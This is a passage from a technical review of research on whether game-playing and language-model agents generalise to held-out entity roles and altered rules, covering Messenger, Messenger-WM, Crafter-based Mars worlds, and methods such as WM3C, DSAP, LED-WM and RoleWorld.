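c_i at time t  depends on  l_i, the whole state at t−1, the action at t−1
```

Here c_i is a block and l_i is the language component that controls it. The verb never directly changes the object block, but it can affect that block through the previous state. A model that has learned "push" and "mug" from different tasks should then be able to combine them.

Many different hidden states could explain the same images, so a model might mix the verb and the object in both blocks. Wang and Huang prove a theorem that rules this out under five assumptions:

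1. The observation and reward are a smooth, invertible function of the hidden state and noise.
2. States with zero probability make up a negligible part of the space.
3. The probabilities of states change smoothly.
4. The numbers in the hidden state are independent of one another, given the language component, the previous state and the action.
5. A block with n numbers has at least n + 1 values of its language component, and these affect the block in sufficiently different ways.

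The theorem then guarantees that each learned block is an invertible transformation of the true one and contains nothing from the other blocks. The number of tasks required grows with the sum of the block sizes if researchers identify the blocks one at a time, but with the product if a single model has to identify them all at once, because each value of one component must then occur with enough values of the others.

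WM3C builds on DreamerV3, a world-model agent. It adds training terms that raise the mutual information between each language component and its own block, and lower it between that component and the other blocks. Wang and Huang derive these terms from conditional independence, so they don't penalise a clean object block just because some objects usually occur with certain verbs. Learned masks also limit which parts of the state the model uses to predict images and rewards.

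In a simulation whose hidden state had three blocks of two numbers each, WM3C trained on 24 of the 27 combinations of language values. Each learned block explained about 93% of the variation in its matching true block and at most 12% in the others. On the three remaining combinations, WM3C predicted the hidden state better than DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another world-model agent.

Their robot experiments used 18 training tasks from Meta-World, a simulated set of tasks for a robot arm. Seven test tasks combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways. In six of the seven, the object had occurred with only one verb in training:

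| Object | Only verb in training | Verb at test |
|---|---|---|
| Faucet | Open | Close |
| Mug | Pull | Push |
| Handle | Pull | Press |
| Drawer | Open | Close |
| Window | Close | Open |
| Plate | Retrieve | Push |

Testing WM3C on recombined tasks is close to testing it on a held-out role. A robot that had learned to open anything that looked like a drawer would do the wrong thing when told to close one. Over three runs, WM3C reached higher average success rates on these tasks than DreamerV3 and a standard agent without a world model.

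However, each agent trained for another 250,000 steps on each test task, almost as many as the roughly 280,000 steps per task in the original training. The result shows that WM3C learns new combinations faster, but not that it can follow them without training on them first.

The theorem probably doesn't cover these experiments either. The training tasks have ten verbs, enough for a verb block of at most nine numbers, but the network's blocks are much larger. Twelve of the 14 objects occur with only one verb, far less variety than a single model needs to identify both blocks. Wang and Huang acknowledge that practical applications may not meet every condition.

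Another test altered each block and then reconstructed the image. Altering the verb block made the end of the robot's arm disappear but didn't change the object. Altering the object block changed the object but not the arm. So the blocks seem to be separate, at least in what they contribute to the image.

WM3C receives one instruction at a time, already divided into verb and object. Wang and Huang suggest that a language model could divide long or ambiguous instructions this way. A Messenger agent would need more than WM3C provides, because it has to find out which description belongs to which symbol.

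### A hidden cause of both state and goal

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, start from a causal graph instead of a set of environments. They study agents whose goal is a target state, such as a block at a certain height. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, and theirs is an unobserved factor z that affects both the current state s and the goal g. The shape of a block is one example. Since the goal also affects the action a, there is a non-causal route from state to action:

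```
s ← z → g → a
```

An agent can learn a link between state and action that exists only because of z, and fail when z changes. If z were known, *backdoor adjustment* would remove the bias:

```
P(a | do(s)) = Σ_z P(a | s, z) P(z)
```

The term do(s) means someone sets the state instead of observing it. The formula weights each value of z by how common it is overall, not by how often it occurs with s.

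Because z is hidden, Wang and colleagues' method, DSAP, learns a second graph, G, as a stand-in. G records which state variables and actions influence which variables at the next step. DSAP uses G to remove irrelevant variables from the state, then gives the policy the simplified state, the goal and G. It averages over several sampled graphs to approximate the adjustment.

G may not remove all the confounding. The simplified state still depends on s, so a path through z and g that bypasses G still connects it to the action. The method may work mainly because G filters out irrelevant variables.

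The results are good. The tests replaced a block with a sphere in a lifting task and increased the table's friction in a wiping task. In a stacking task, they changed the blocks' shapes and colours and added an immovable block. The success rates in the results table are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Lifting | Wiping | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard agent | 24% | 22% | 26% |
| ICIL, which learns invariant features | 76% | 65% | 58% |
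| GRADER, which learns a causal graph | 89% | 82% | 87% |
| DSAP | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| DSAP without the simplified state | 70% | 72% | 58% |

ICIL did far better than the standard agent, which is more encouraging for invariance than the image benchmark results were. The methods that learned a causal graph did better still. The standard deviations for DSAP and GRADER were between 9 and 13 points, so DSAP's lead is convincing only on the wiping task. Wang and colleagues also describe DSAP as the best method on three further tasks, but on one of them, reaching, it succeeded 92.8% of the time, while another method, CDL, succeeded 94.8% of the time.

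The designer's choice of pairings in Messenger is a similar confounder, but backdoor adjustment requires examples of each state under each value of the confounder. If the dog is never the goal in a training game, there are no data to estimate what the agent should do when it is, so the agent has to get that from the manual.

### Which methods faced new roles in text?

None of these experiments tested an agent zero-shot on held-out roles that it had to read in a text.

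| Method | What changed at test | Did text give the change? | Further training before the final score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM on Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | No | No |
| Invariant prediction for block MDPs | Background colour, camera angle, spurious inputs | No | No |
| WM3C on robot tasks | Pairing of verb and object | Yes, already split into components | Yes, 250,000 steps per task |
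| DSAP on robot tasks | Shape, colour, friction, distracting objects | No, goals were target states | None described for the lifting, wiping and stacking tests |

Messenger's stage 1 would suit the missing test because its entities don't move. Researchers could train EMMA with and without an invariance penalty, treating each role assignment as an environment. They would need to choose the settings on one group of held-out pairings and report results on another, so that the validation games didn't show which pairings appeared in the test.

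## Do agents fail on new roles or on new movements?

Some agents clearly fail on new roles alone. In Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan's experiments, txt2π won 98% of training games but only 2.5% of test games in stage 1 of Messenger, where the entities don't move. An agent that walks to a random entity wins about a third of these games, so txt2π's low score can't be explained by unfamiliar wording or unfamiliar trios of entities leaving it to guess.

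Dynalang probably fails in the same way. *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023) introduced this world-model agent, which takes in one image and one token of text per time step, compresses both into an internal state and learns to predict the next state. The paper gives only training results for Messenger, where Dynalang beat EMMA and was the only method to make real progress on stage 3. Nguyen and Lee retrained it with the published settings, and it won 0.03%, 0.04% and 0.03% of test games in stages 1, 2 and 3. An agent that moves at random wins 7.8% of stage 1 games. If the retrained agent learned the training games as well as the original did, it must have memorised the roles in them.

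Agents with a lookup like EMMA's do well in stage 1 but lose more games in stage 2. The stage 2 test changes both the roles and the mix of movements, so the cause of these agents' failures is harder to identify.

### Three tests in Messenger-WM

Zhang and colleagues built Messenger-WM, their benchmark for world models, from stage 2 of Messenger. It has 1,536 training games, with 66 recordings of each. Simple scripted players made the recordings by trying to win, fetching the message, keeping away from danger, walking into the enemy or moving at random. There are three tests:

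- **NewCombo:** the three entities never appeared together in training, but each keeps a role and a movement pattern that it had there.
- **NewAttr:** the trio is familiar, but each entity has a new role, a new movement pattern or both.
- **NewAll:** the trio is new, and so is at least one attribute of each entity.

NewCombo is a useful control because it measures how much an unfamiliar trio lowers performance when nothing else about the entities changes. But NewAttr doesn't separate roles from movements.

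To score a world model, Zhang and colleagues fed it the actions from a recorded game and compared the game it predicted with the real one. Reward precision is the share of predicted rewards, good or bad, that were correct. Distance error is the difference between the predicted and real distances from the player to each entity.

| World model | Reward precision, NewCombo | Reward precision, NewAttr | Distance error, NewCombo | Distance error, NewAttr |
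|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 39% | 20% | 2.04 | 2.91 |
| Standard Transformer | 68% | 43% | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| ChatGPT lookup | 75% | 34% | 0.89 | 2.74 |
| EMMA-LWM | 88% | 69% | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Oracle parser | 93% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The distance error mostly reflects errors in predicting movement, since the player follows the same recorded actions in both games. Reward precision depends on both roles and movements, because the model has to predict that the player will touch an entity and what will happen when it does.

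The model without text, which misclassified the whale with the message as an enemy, also predicted the whale's and the queen's movements incorrectly in the same game. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies inside each world model, with an expert suggesting the best action in each imagined state, and tested them in the real games. Policies from the model without text averaged 0.75 of a possible 1.5 points on NewCombo, where what the model had learned about each entity still held and was helpful, but −0.41 on NewAttr, where it led them astray because it was no longer true.

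The standard Transformer processes the manual with ordinary attention, without a separate step that finds each entity's description. On the same training data, it did as well as EMMA-LWM with some random seeds and as badly as the model without text with others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the architecture doesn't favour general solutions strongly enough. This looks like the identification problem again, with several rules fitting the training games and the seed determining which one the model learns.

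EMMA-LWM uses EMMA's lookup, but it adds the retrieved vector to the entity's identity vector instead of replacing it:

```
input for entity c = identity vector + vector retrieved from the manual
```

Identity therefore stays available throughout, and EMMA-LWM still performed fairly well with new attributes. The oracle parser, which received a perfect summary of every description, did somewhat better, but its distance error still rose by more than half from NewCombo to NewAttr. It had trouble simulating unfamiliar movements even though its input specified exactly how each entity would move.

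In the ChatGPT lookup, ChatGPT decided which entity each description was about, and the world model had to learn only what the rest of the description meant. Zhang and colleagues partly blame its weak results on ChatGPT's mistakes. But ChatGPT identified all three entities in 93% of the NewAttr test games and 90% of the NewCombo ones, so its mistakes can't explain why reward precision fell from 75% to 34%. The distance error on NewAttr was also nearly as large as for the model without text. The world model seems to have relied on identity even though it usually had the right description. Finding the right description may not be enough if identity is still in the input, though EMMA-LWM shows that keeping identity doesn't always lead to this failure.

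### How LED-WM uses movement

Nguyen and Lee's agent, LED-WM, published in November 2025, puts an EMMA-style lookup inside DreamerV3. Its main change to the lookup is that the query includes how the entity has been moving as well as its symbol. At each time step t, LED-WM calculates:

```
D = (unit vector from agent to entity) · (unit vector of the entity's last move)
```

Suppose the agent is at (5, 5). An entity that moves from (5, 9) to (5, 8) is moving directly toward the agent, so D is −1. An entity that moves from (5, 7) to (5, 8) is moving directly away, so D is +1. A sideways step from (4, 8) to (5, 8) gives 0. The formula is undefined for an entity that doesn't move, so the program has to assign a value.

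A small network turns the entity's symbol and its history of D values into the query. The rest of the lookup works much as in EMMA, but the frozen language model is T5 instead of BERT. The world model uses the resulting grid to predict future internal states, rewards and whether the game continues. The policy then learns from games that the world model simulates, with no expert demonstrations and no planning at test time.

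DreamerV3 normally has a decoder, which learns to reconstruct the observation from the internal state. Nguyen and Lee removed it because they found it hurt generalisation. They don't explain why it did, but possibly it's because reconstructing a grid with a dog on it requires the internal state to record that the entity is a dog. Dynalang has such a decoder for both images and text, which may be part of why it fails on new games.

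Removing the decoder slowed training, so LED-WM learns to predict rewards several steps ahead. It also gives extra weight to rare outcomes, because wins are rare early in training and losses are rare later.

On Messenger-WM, LED-WM earned average returns of 1.31 on NewCombo, 1.15 on NewAttr and 1.16 on NewAll. The best results for EMMA-LWM were 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62. Unlike LED-WM, EMMA-LWM learned from fixed recordings and its policies had expert help, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the new encoder. LED-WM's own scores are more informative. Its average return was about 0.16 points lower with new attributes, and adding an unfamiliar trio didn't lower it further.

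### Stage 2 against stage 2-dev

The original Messenger stages give a less even picture. All the figures below are test win rates.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 2-dev | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, with curriculum | 85% | 85% | n/a | 10% |
| Conceptual RL | 88% | 76% | n/a | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 51.6% | 96.6% | 35.0% |

The EMMA row differs from the one in Nguyen and Lee's paper, which lists EMMA's training scores with a curriculum (88%, 95% and 22%) as test results. In their row for EMMA without a curriculum, the 45% in stage 2 comes from Peng and colleagues, but the figures for stages 1 and 3 match Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan's results with a curriculum.

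Nguyen and Lee suggest that LED-WM did worse than Conceptual RL in stage 2 because Conceptual RL has an explicit mechanism against two biases in the training data: the single mix of movements, and spurious correlations between identity and role, such as "a dog is always a goal". They propose adding a similar mechanism to LED-WM.

The part about identity and role doesn't fit their own results. According to their summary of the tests, stage 2 and stage 2-dev both have new role assignments, new trios and new wording, but only stage 2 adds new combinations of movements. LED-WM has no penalty on identity, yet it won every game in stage 1 and 96.6% of stage 2-dev games, so new roles barely lowered its win rate in those tests. The 45-point drop from stage 2-dev to stage 2 therefore probably comes from the new combinations of movements.

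The part about movement is more plausible, but Conceptual RL's penalty on identity doesn't address it directly, because the penalty concerns the entity's symbol, which is the same whether the entity chases or flees. In the corrected row, EMMA also won more stage 2 games than Conceptual RL without penalising identity, which is another reason for doubt.

Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan ran a similar pair of tests on EMMA in the first version of their paper. One test had new roles but the same movements as in training. The other also had two chasing entities instead of one.

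| Agent | New roles, training movements | New roles, two chasers |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 90% | 79% |
| EMMA with the true map | 93% | 82% |

EMMA and the version with the true map both lost 11 points when the movements changed. The version with the true map always has the right description, so EMMA's additional losses probably didn't come from its lookup. An agent can know the roles and still not know how to get past a second chaser. New roles, trios and wording together account for at most the 10% of games that EMMA lost in the first test.

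Some of the drop in performance may come from certain combinations of movements being harder, rather than from a failure to generalise. If the message and the goal both flee, the agent has to chase two entities. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan allowed 64 steps for a stage 2 game, but Nguyen and Lee allowed only 32, so LED-WM could have lost some games that it would have won with more time. Human experts won 98% of the games, so they are winnable given enough time.

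Agents also lose games because they read the manuals poorly. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan changed the manuals in EMMA's stage 2 test games but kept the mix of roles and movements the same. EMMA's win rate fell from 85% to 75% when the manuals used synonyms it had never seen, and to 33% when one description was missing. They also trained and tested EMMA with some negated descriptions, such as "the mage is not the message". It then won 59% of stage 2 test games, but the win rate varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

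### Movement can be a shortcut too

EMMA lost 11 points when the movements changed, but LED-WM lost 45. One possible reason is that stage 2's training games let an agent find the right description without knowing any names. Every training game has exactly one chasing, one fleeing and one immobile entity. If the manual describes the goal as fleeing, the agent can find the goal by watching which entity flees, without learning which symbol is the plane. At test, two entities may flee, so movement alone no longer identifies the goal.

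LED-WM can learn this rule easily because its query includes movement, while EMMA's doesn't. EMMA also began training in stage 1, where nothing moves and names are the only way to match descriptions to entities, whereas LED-WM trained on each stage separately.

A rough calculation shows what such an agent would score. Suppose it matches descriptions by movement alone, guesses between entities that move alike, and otherwise plays perfectly. Three entities with three possible movement patterns can move in 27 ways:

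| Movements in the game | Combinations | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 6 | All |
| Two alike | 18 | 1/2 |
| All alike | 3 | 1/6 |

If all 27 combinations are equally common, the agent wins (6 + 9 + 0.5) / 27, or about 57% of games. If the test leaves out the six familiar combinations, the agent wins 9.5 / 21, or about 45%. LED-WM's win rate of 51.6% is between the two. EMMA won 45% when Peng and colleagues trained it without stage 1. This shortcut could explain that result too, because EMMA's policy receives the last three grids and could match movements itself.

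The agreement could be a coincidence, since the exact mix of movements in the test is uncertain. But the same explanation also fits LED-WM's good results elsewhere. In stage 2-dev, all three movements are always different, so the rule works. In Messenger-WM, some training games have two entities with the same movement, so an agent can't rely on movement alone. Nguyen and Lee consider stage 2 harder than Messenger-WM for a related reason: an agent must overcome the bias towards a single mix of movements.

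It would also suggest a different reason for Conceptual RL's 76% without a curriculum. The method's information bottleneck penalises everything the concept takes from the text, including the words for movement. If training removed those words, the policy couldn't match them to its observations of the grid and would have to rely on names. The benefit would then come from the bottleneck rather than from the penalty on identity.

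Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to remove the D values from LED-WM's query and retrain it on stage 2. If the explanation is right, the stage 2 score should rise. A quicker test would be to check whether, in games with two chasers, LED-WM's attention weights for each chaser are equal across both descriptions of a chaser.

Nguyen and Lee ran one experiment that could have shown whether the fault lies in the world model or the policy. For each test game, they used LED-WM to generate 60 imagined games and estimate how well its policy would do. If the estimate was low, they trained the policy further on imagined games. This raised the average return from 1.448 to 1.451 in stage 2-dev and from −0.11 to −0.01 in stage 3. They conclude that the world model generalises to the test games, but neither stage has new movement combinations, and their table has no result for stage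 2.

### Look-alikes in stage 3

In stage 3, movement is a legitimate cue, because it is the only way to tell two mages apart. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring into the Unseen*, added movement to EMMA's lookup in a simpler way than LED-WM does. Their agent, EMMA-BBP, works as follows:

1. The agent stands still for four rounds.
2. A program compares each entity's position in the first and fourth rounds and labels it as chasing, fleeing or immobile.
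3. The label joins the entity's symbol in the query, so that a fleeing mage and an immobile mage have different queries.
4. A separate language model compares these labels with the manual's six sentences and keeps the five that match best. This is meant to remove the misleading sentence.

| Agent | Training games won | Test games won |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 31.6% | 13.8% |
| EMMA, misleading sentence removed perfectly | 33.7% | 17.4% |
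| EMMA-BBP without sentence removal | 67.8% | 27.5% |
| EMMA-BBP | 61.2% | 27.9% |
| EMMA-BBP, misleading sentence removed perfectly | 63.7% | 29.0% |

The movement labels produced almost all of the improvement. The sentence filter kept the right five sentences in only 63% of test games, mainly because the labels were often wrong. A chasing entity doesn't always approach within four rounds, so the program can mislabel its movement.

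EMMA-BBP doubled EMMA's test score, which Cao and colleagues describe as doubling its ability to generalise. But it also nearly doubled the training score, and the gap between the two scores grew from about 18 points to 33. EMMA-BBP evidently learned the game much better, but these scores are not evidence that it copes better with new roles.

New movement combinations can't explain that gap, because stage 3 has none at test. New roles are unlikely to explain it either. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan's version of EMMA with the true map won 85% of stage 3 training games and 80% of test games, a drop of only five points even though roles, trios and wording all changed. The most likely cause is that EMMA-BBP still matches descriptions to entities less reliably in new games, so stage 3 probably tests mostly grounding.

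### The missing experiment

Stage 2 and stage 2-dev cover only half of the comparison, since the roles are new in both.

| | Training movements | New movement combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar roles | A: no test | B: no test |
| Held-out roles | C: stage 2-dev | D: stage 2 |

With win rates for all four cells, a researcher could calculate:

```
cost of new roles      = A − C
cost of new movements  = A − B
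interaction            = (C − D) − (A − B)
```

The interaction shows whether new movements do more harm when the roles are also new. This could happen if an agent confused by the movements falls back on the roles it remembers. For LED-WM, C is 96.6% and D is 51.6%. Suppose A is 98%. If B were 55%, new movements alone would lower performance by 43 points, and roles would hardly matter. If B were 90%, new movements alone would lower it by only eight points. Most of the drop in stage 2 would then come from combining them with new roles, and Nguyen and Lee's explanation would be largely right. Current results make the first outcome more likely but can't exclude the second.

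Messenger has enough unused games to fill the two empty cells. If its split follows the strict rule that no pairing of entity and role occurs in both training and evaluation, then in 416 of the 1,320 possible games every entity has a familiar role, meaning one it also has in training. Training uses 44 of these games, and the other 372 all mix entities from different groups. Of the 64 games with only held-out roles, 54 also mix groups. A researcher could therefore test 54 games of each kind, all with unfamiliar entity trios and with descriptions from the same held-out set, and run each game with both kinds of movement. They could use the remaining 318 games with familiar roles to choose between versions of a model, so that the choice wouldn't favour success on held-out roles.

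Each agent would train twice, once with the penalty on identity and once without, using the same code and number of steps. If the penalty works by weakening the identity–role shortcut, it should raise C and D and have little effect on A and B. If it raises B as much as D, it must be helping in some other way, perhaps by adding noise. The information bottleneck would need its own comparison, because Conceptual RL combines it with the penalty.

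LED-WM alone would be a poor choice for this experiment because it already wins nearly every game in C, so a penalty could hardly improve its results. It would make sense to add an agent more likely to rely on identity, such as EMMA with each symbol's vector added back to its input. A third agent, given the true roles and trained on every combination of movements, would show how many games can be won within the time limit.

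The number of training runs also matters. Peng and colleagues' stage 2 result for EMMA had a standard deviation of 12 points. With that much variation, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so a real ten-point effect could easily go unnoticed. Nguyen and Lee estimate that training LED-WM for stage 2 takes 24 hours on one H100 graphics card. Ten runs with the penalty and ten without would take about 480 hours on that card, and the four tests would need no further training.

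Part of the experiment would need no training. The code's documentation, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, describes trained EMMA weights for each stage, which a researcher could run on all four cells. It also lists a separate version of the test called "test-se", apparently the one with training movements. Messenger-WM could also provide a first estimate if someone sorted its 204 NewAttr test games by whether the entities had new roles, new movements or both.

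## Do language-model agents have the same problem?

A Messenger agent learns about dogs from 44 training games, whereas a language model has read an enormous amount of text about dogs, cows and stones before it plays its first game. In most of that text, cows are harmless and mining stone produces stone. The model has also learned from this text that "hound" means dog and "foe" means enemy, so it starts with much of the reading ability that EMMA has to learn. But if cows attack in a new game, what the model has read about them will mislead it.

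Researchers can't strictly hold out a role from a language model, because nobody can list every role in its pretraining text, and even an unusual one, such as a cow that kills, probably appears in some story. Instead, they choose roles that contradict common sense. The model's associations between entities and roles are right in most games, so removing them wouldn't be sensible. The agent has to override an association only when the current game contradicts it.

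### Hostile cows and stone that yields diamonds

Crafter is a survival game similar to Minecraft. The player explores a 64 by 64 grid, sees only a small part of it at a time, and tries to unlock 22 achievements, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, altered the rules of this game without adding any new objects. They made three types of change:

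- **Terrain:** where materials are found and what is safe to walk on. Lava may be harmless.
- **Survival:** which creatures attack and what is good to eat. Cows may shoot arrows.
- **Task dependency:** what mining yields and what crafting costs. Stone may yield diamonds, and a table may cost diamonds instead of wood.

A program checks that every achievement is still possible. Seven altered worlds combine these changes in different ways. The agent earns 1 point for each achievement and gains or loses 0.1 for each health point gained or lost.

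Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 with ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. A program described the screen in words, and the prompt warned that some rules differed from Minecraft's. GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the original game. Tang and colleagues also tested DreamerV3, the world-model agent that LED-WM builds on, which learns from images and starts with no information about cows. The table gives average rewards.

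| World | GPT-4 with ReAct | DreamerV3 trained in that world | DreamerV3 trained only in the default world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Task dependency | 5.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Terrain and task dependency | 4.8 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Survival and task dependency | 1.5 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
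| All three | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Average of the seven altered worlds | 4.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

GPT-4 lost 40% of its reward on average in the altered worlds, but not all of that loss comes from mistaken beliefs. DreamerV3 lost nearly a third even when it trained for a million steps in each world, so the altered worlds seem harder to learn or survive in. The two agents differ most in the world with new survival rules and new task dependencies, where GPT-4 lost 81% and the freshly trained DreamerV3 only 17%.

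Even there, GPT-4 may have failed partly because it could see only its last few steps, while DreamerV3 had a million steps to learn from. Skilled human players reached 16 to 18 achievements in the altered worlds after five practice episodes.

The version of DreamerV3 trained only in the default world has the same problem as a Messenger agent that learned fixed roles. It recognises the cow and the stone, but it learned what they do under the default rules and has no text to correct what it learned. Its average score of 3.6 is less than half of what the same design scored when trained in each world.

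Tang and colleagues also examined transcripts from their own method, Induction from Reflection (IfR), in which the model regularly reviews its recent play and writes down the rules it infers. In one altered world, mining a diamond by hand yields coal. The agent avoided this because the default game requires an iron pickaxe. It once mined a diamond by accident and received coal, but recorded the rule that diamond blocks give diamonds. In another case, it correctly noted that a table requires diamonds, then planned to gather more wood for it. After five episodes, at most 68% of its recorded rules were correct, and they covered no more than 28% of the true rules.

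These transcripts are better evidence of stubborn beliefs than the average rewards are. A cleaner test would keep an altered world unchanged but replace the familiar names with invented words, calling the attacking animal a "blick" instead of a cow. The world would be just as hard, so any improvement would have to come from removing the name. Tang and colleagues' comparisons don't include this test.

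### Rules written as code

If a language model notes a rule and then ignores it, one remedy is to let a program enforce the rule. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, built an agent that does this without changing the model's weights:

1. The language model predicts whether an action will succeed, and the agent compares the prediction with what happens.
2. The model infers rules from the recorded play, such as that crafting fails when no table is nearby.
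3. It turns the rules into short Python functions, and a selection step keeps a small set that corrects as many wrong predictions as possible.
4. The functions check each planned action. If they disagree with the model's prediction, they override it and return a suggestion, and the model plans again.

The agent also keeps a graph of what each item requires and a map of what it has seen. In the seven altered worlds of Mars, it earned an average reward of 6.7, compared with 5.5 for IfR and 4.6 for ReAct. It earned 13.8 in the survival world, compared with 9.5 in the default world, so an altered world can also be easier for an agent that learns its rules. With all three changes at once, it earned only 1.3. The agent's learned knowledge eventually corrected 92% of the wrong predictions in a test collection.

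Zhou and colleagues argue that code makes the model follow rules that contradict its prior knowledge, whereas IfR can only put rules in the prompt, and the model may not use them. The transcript about the table supports this argument, but their ablation weakens it. When the graph and the map were removed, leaving only the code rules, the agent's average fell by 24% to about 5.1, slightly below IfR's. Enforcement therefore can't account for the agent's whole advantage over IfR.

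WALL-E 2.0's rules also refer to particular objects. A rule that stone yields diamonds is useless in the next world, where stone may yield coal, so the agent has to start again.

### RoleWorld: rules about roles

In RoleWorld, Xiao and colleagues write the rules about roles instead of objects. A role is any way that an object behaves when something interacts with it, which is a broader meaning than in Messenger. One role is the source provider, which gives the player a resource.

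A *role prototype* describes such a function without naming an object. It specifies which other roles the same object can have, which parameters can differ between objects, and which states can change during play. For a source provider, the parameters include the tool it requires and the resource it yields. A *transition rule* then says what happens:

```
event:         the player harvests an object
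participants:  the object must be a source provider
condition:     the player has the tool that the object requires
effect:        the player receives what the object yields
```

This is a simplified version in words, since the real rules are executable code. In the default world, mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe and yields stone. If it yields diamonds in another world, the rule above still holds and only one parameter changes. A cow that attacks needs a different role, but zombies already attack in the default world, so a prototype for that role should be available. The cow's case would then be close to a held-out role in Messenger, because the entity and the role are both familiar but the pairing is new.

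A large language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as a teacher and builds the prototypes and rules from at most five episodes in the default world. It tests candidate rules against recorded play and merges those that differ only in details. It also writes a program that presents the role information to the model that will play. This program and some fixed instructions make up what Xiao and colleagues call the *skill*. One instruction is to rely on evidence even when an object's familiar name suggests something else.

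A smaller model then plays in the altered world without the teacher. The prototypes, rules, skill and model weights stay fixed, and only the roles assigned to each object and their parameters can change.

### How RoleWorld changes its mind

RoleWorld doesn't discard the old assignments. It keeps them as starting guesses with probabilities attached. For each interaction, it calculates what every plausible combination of roles and parameters, H, would have predicted. It then updates the probabilities:

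```
new P(H) ∝ old P(H) × P(observed outcome | H)
```

Suppose RoleWorld starts with a 95% probability that a cow is harmless and a 5% probability that it is an attacker that hurts a nearby player half the time. If the player stands beside the cow for one step and nothing happens, the probability that it is harmless rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.025), or about 97%. If the player gets hurt and the cow is the only possible cause, the probability that it is an attacker rises to 100%, despite the strong initial belief, because a harmless cow could not have caused the injury.

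When none of the current hypotheses could have produced the outcome, RoleWorld looks for new ones, starting with the smallest change. If it predicted that a tree would give wood and the tree gave coal, a different parameter explains the result. If the type of effect was wrong, it looks for a different role. It accepts a revision only if it explains everything observed so far in the episode better than the old version did.

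The agent that never tried mining a diamond by hand shows that waiting for surprises is not enough. The skill therefore identifies which roles and requirements are still unverified and encourages the player model to test one when the result could affect its next decision.

### RoleWorld's results

Xiao and colleagues tested the method in the seven altered worlds of Mars, using Qwen3-8B (a small open model) and GPT-5.6 Luna as players. The table gives average rewards over nine random seeds per world. PoE-World and WorldCoder build world models as programs. PoE-World combines many small programs organised by object type.

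| Method | Practice before the test | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| IfR | Five episodes in each altered world | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| PoE-World | Five episodes in each altered world | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| WALL-E | Five episodes in each altered world | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| WorldCoder | Up to five episodes in the default world | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| RoleWorld | Up to five episodes in the default world | 6.5 | 8.1 |

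RoleWorld had the highest average reward in the altered worlds with both models, although three of its competitors had practised in those worlds. Its lead over IfR shrank from 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B to 1.3 with Luna, so a more capable player model seems to need less help. Xiao and colleagues don't report rewards for the default world, so their results don't show how much the alterations reduced each method's reward.

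WorldCoder is the fairest comparison with RoleWorld because it had the same practice and teacher model. However, RoleWorld also has its skill, and the ablations with Qwen3-8B suggest the skill matters a great deal.

| Version | Average reward | Reward in the task-dependency world |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone, with no reasoning step | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| RoleWorld without the skill | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Without encouragement to test roles | 3.6 | 1.2 |
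| No changes to roles or parameters | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Changes to parameters only | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Full RoleWorld | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Full role system, with a hand-written planner instead of Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 8.3 |

Without the skill, Qwen3-8B still received the most probable roles and their predicted effects but did barely better than with no role information, so having this information was not enough to make it act on the roles. The hand-written planner used the same role system and earned nearly twice as much as the full version. It selects actions by their predicted effects and uses no prior assumptions about what a cow does. However, some of the gain must come from its searching and navigating more systematically than a small language model.

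The task-dependency world gives the clearest evidence for changing roles. Changing parameters alone raised the reward from 0.9 to 1.4, while changing roles as well raised it to 6.8. That world accounted for more than half of the total benefit of adaptation. In three of the other worlds, the version that never changed anything did slightly better than the full method.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether feedback could repair starting guesses that they had deliberately damaged in the default world. They replaced 90% of 30 correct role assignments with random wrong ones. After 100 deliberate tests, RoleWorld had recovered all 30 roles. After 300, it also had about 95% of the parameters right, and its prediction error had fallen from 89% to 3%. When they damaged 90% of the parameters and left the roles alone, only 65% of the parameters were right after 300 tests. A wrong role usually leads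 to predictions of the wrong type of effect, which are easy to notice, while a wrong parameter may matter only in rare circumstances.

These repairs relied on a library that already contained every role the world required. RoleWorld can assign an existing role to a new object, but it can't create a new role during play.

### Finding out a role and reading it

RoleWorld and EMMA both use an entity's identity to look something up and then act on its role. EMMA looks up a sentence in the manual, while RoleWorld looks up its current hypotheses. RoleWorld keeps a version of the identity–role shortcut, because a cow's identity determines the first guess about its role. Unlike in txt2π, this guess has an explicit probability, which evidence from the current game can reduce to zero.

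But RoleWorld has to make mistakes to learn. It can recover from them in Mars, where a cow's attack takes away a little health and an episode can last 1,000 steps. An agent needs the manual when mistakes are irreversible, as in Messenger's stage 1, where touching the wrong entity ends the game and the feedback comes too late to help.

Mars also offers a small test of reading, because Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true rules of two worlds in its prompt.

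| World | ReAct without the rules | ReAct with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.7 | 7.9 |
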